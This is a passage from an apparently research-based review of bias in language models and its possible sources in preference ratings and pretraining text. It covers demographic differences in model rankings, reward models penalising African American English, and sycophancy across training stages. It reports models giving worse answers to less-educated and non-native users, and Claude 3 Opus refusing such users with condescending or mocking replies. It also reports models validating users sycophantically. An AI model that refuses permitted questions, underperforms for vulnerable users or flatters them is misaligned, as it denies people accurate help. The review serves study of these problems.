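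These people were a minority only in how they rated replies, and they may have had no demographic characteristic in common. This makes the proposed remedy easier to apply, because it doesn't require asking anyone's race or age. It sorts people by which of two models better predicts their conversations, then refines each model on its own group. This method predicted satisfaction more accurately, especially for under-represented users. But the study tested only predictions of ratings, and a company would still have to use them to write better replies.

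### Who casts the votes

To find out whether a pooled vote overrides a demographic group's preferences, researchers have to know who voted. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that recorded the age, ethnicity and politics of 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and said which was better. The project compared 28 models.

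Models' rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A company that relied on ratings from young users could therefore choose a model that older people like less.

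The differences between ethnic groups were modest, and chance may explain part of them, since many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores. But the statistical model adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it could miss a stronger preference found mainly in a smaller group, such as older Black Americans. The study also did not compare people by schooling or disability. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the results were ties, so such short conversations may reveal little about the risks that matter most to vulnerable people.

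Public rating sites often record much less about their voters. The French government's compar:IA lets anyone compare two anonymous models, and it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. It does not require an account or ask for age, schooling or any other demographic information. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *compar:IA* that, as a result, nobody can compare groups of voters or reweight the votes to match the French population.

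Asking for less information is reasonable because it protects people's privacy and makes it easier to take part, and because schools use the site heavily. But the votes are also meant for training new models. Of 25 people who had asked for the data and answered a survey, 32% said they mostly used it for this. The site's makers are considering optional questions about voters' backgrounds, which would help, although the people who answered them might not be typical either.

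Guessing whose views a reward model has learned is risky. Elle compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents by having the models score each possible answer to 493 opinion questions. The scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South who had less formal education, although one might expect a closer match with well-educated city dwellers, who may be more likely to work in technology.

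Models whose results differed in many other ways still ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. This does not mean that less-educated Southerners control the ratings, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score would match any group whose members were evenly divided. A model can also favor a group's opinions while giving low scores to the way its members write.

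### Dialect in reward models and assistants

Reward models seem to score AAE lower. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on AAE texts and often gave mainstream English higher scores. They also gave higher scores to replies that steered the conversation towards mainstream English. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to avoid AAE even with people who write it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a training step based on ratings disadvantages AAE speakers, but it does not show where the preference began. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may have picked up the preference before it was trained on any ratings.

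Finished assistants have a similar preference. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets by AAE speakers and translations of those tweets into standard English. Each model received the beginning of a tweet and two possible endings, one in each dialect. The standard ending was more predictable to all six, even when the beginning was in AAE. When asked to choose the better ending for an AAE beginning, Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the standard one 59.9% of the time. The preference was strongest for sentences with constructions such as "ain't nobody". Part of the preference probably reflects the rarity of AAE spellings in written text, which would make an AAE ending harder to predict whatever came before it.

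The study also tested a way to reduce the preference without retraining. Models represent text internally as lists of numbers. The study measured the average difference between these lists for AAE and standard English, then added a small amount of that difference while the model was writing. This technique, called activation steering, made the models choose the matching AAE ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often, compared with 6 to 12 points for additional training. For Phi-4, the share rose from 39.3% to 58.3%.

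Three native AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original 9.8% of the time. Even so, every steered model still chose the standard ending in at least a third of cases. Users may disagree about whether they want an assistant to write in AAE, so a company would do better to let them choose than to switch it on whenever it detects the dialect.

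A model can also draw conclusions about a person from dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, who gave language models tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard English and asked what the writers were like. The models linked AAE with more negative traits, such as being lazy or dirty, although nothing in the text mentioned race. The prejudice also affected the models' judgements about crime and about people's suitability for jobs. Hofmann and colleagues called it covert because the same models described African Americans comparatively favourably when the text mentioned them openly.

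Kondapally and colleagues tested newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, on 2,019 pairs of tweets that had the same meaning but were in different dialects. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When they rated tweets one at a time, they favoured standard English, most clearly in their ratings of how articulate it was. The gap generally grew when the models were given both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was 52% larger. Labelling the dialects often widened the side-by-side gap further, which conflicts with the earlier finding that models' prejudice is less visible when race is explicit. The two studies used different models and questions, so safety training may work against some open stereotypes but not others.

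The side-by-side result matters for hiring, where software may rank one applicant against another. It could also matter for training, because developers sometimes use language models instead of people to choose between two answers. If such a model penalises AAE more when it compares answers directly, its choices could pass the prejudice to the model trained on them, though Kondapally and colleagues did not test this.

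Researchers tried to remove the prejudice by training Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the retrained model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the traits but widened for others. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and widened for eight. A developer who tested the model on only a few traits, one tweet at a time, could easily conclude that the retraining had worked.

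### Answers for people with less schooling

The content of an answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Each question followed a short biography of an imaginary user, and the biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

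On questions about common misconceptions, all three models gave fewer correct answers to users with less schooling and to non-native English speakers. The drop was largest for users in both groups. On school science questions, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less-schooled users in general. Country made less difference when the imaginary user was highly educated, although Claude still did worse for users from Iran.

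Claude also refused to answer less-educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It often answered the same questions correctly for other people. Of its refusals to less-educated users, 44% contained condescending or mocking language, such as imitations of broken English. In one, Claude told a user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse these users more often than they refused anyone else, so training an assistant does not inevitably cause this problem.

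A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers warn that they may exaggerate stereotypes. Few people describe their schooling before asking a science question, but assistants that remember earlier conversations may have collected the same information gradually. The models in this study are several generations old, so its figures are a poor guide to how often current assistants do this.

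Haq and Saldías tested whether the effect depends on stating an identity or only on writing like a member of the group. They had two newer open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete sentences about race, religion, politics and gender. In some prompts they described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man, and in others they wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

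Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals, but writing the instruction in AAE reduced refusals almost to zero. The answers to AAE prompts were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative, especially about politics and religion. The paper suggests that safety training makes the models react to words such as "Black" but not to dialect, so AAE speakers get fuller answers with less protection from hostile content.

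The experiment used one instruction for each dialect, and the instructions differed in more than dialect. The AAE version asked for help and began with "Yo", while the plain standard version did neither. A friendlier request might have reduced refusals in any dialect. The comparison between stated identities is more reliable, because those prompts differed only in the identity stated.

### Ratings or pretraining text

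*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested SmolLM3, a small open model, after each stage of training to find where sycophancy entered. After pretraining, only about a third of the model's answers could be scored, and 37% of those validated the user. The share was 81% after supervised fine-tuning and 74% in the finished model, which had also been trained on preferences between answers. On posts by people who had behaved badly, the share fell from 62% after supervised fine-tuning to 53% in the finished model.

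SmolLM3 already tended to validate people before the preference stage, which slightly reduced that tendency. But the finished model was slightly more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem (95% on general questions, up from 91%). Preference training can therefore reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. This result is compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of ChatGPT users could affect a model quite differently from SmolLM3's preference data.

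Other studies also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, and another that could not reproduce the finding with OpenAI's models. It also cites evidence that human preference datasets reward answers that protect the user's self-image. Several training stages probably contribute, in proportions that vary between models.

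For dialect, the evidence points more strongly to pretraining than to ratings. Haq and Saldías cite research by Deas and colleagues that found African American English (AAE) in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because quality and toxicity filters had removed a disproportionate amount of it. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither human feedback nor larger models removed the covert prejudice, but this doesn't show that feedback created it. Reward models that give lower scores to AAE suggest that ratings may still strengthen the prejudice.

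The cause of the weaker answers to less-educated people is less certain. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, which could teach a model to give such people worse information. They also suggest that training text may reflect prejudice against non-native speakers. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested only finished models, so it cannot distinguish between them.

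A company could test the effect of ratings by training two copies of the same model, one with its customers' ratings and one without, and comparing how they answer speakers of African American English and people with less schooling. It could then release each copy to a separate group of volunteers, retrain it on that group's conversations and see whether the gap grew. The trial would need strict limits on harmful advice, and it would have to count people who stopped leaving ratings as well as those who continued.
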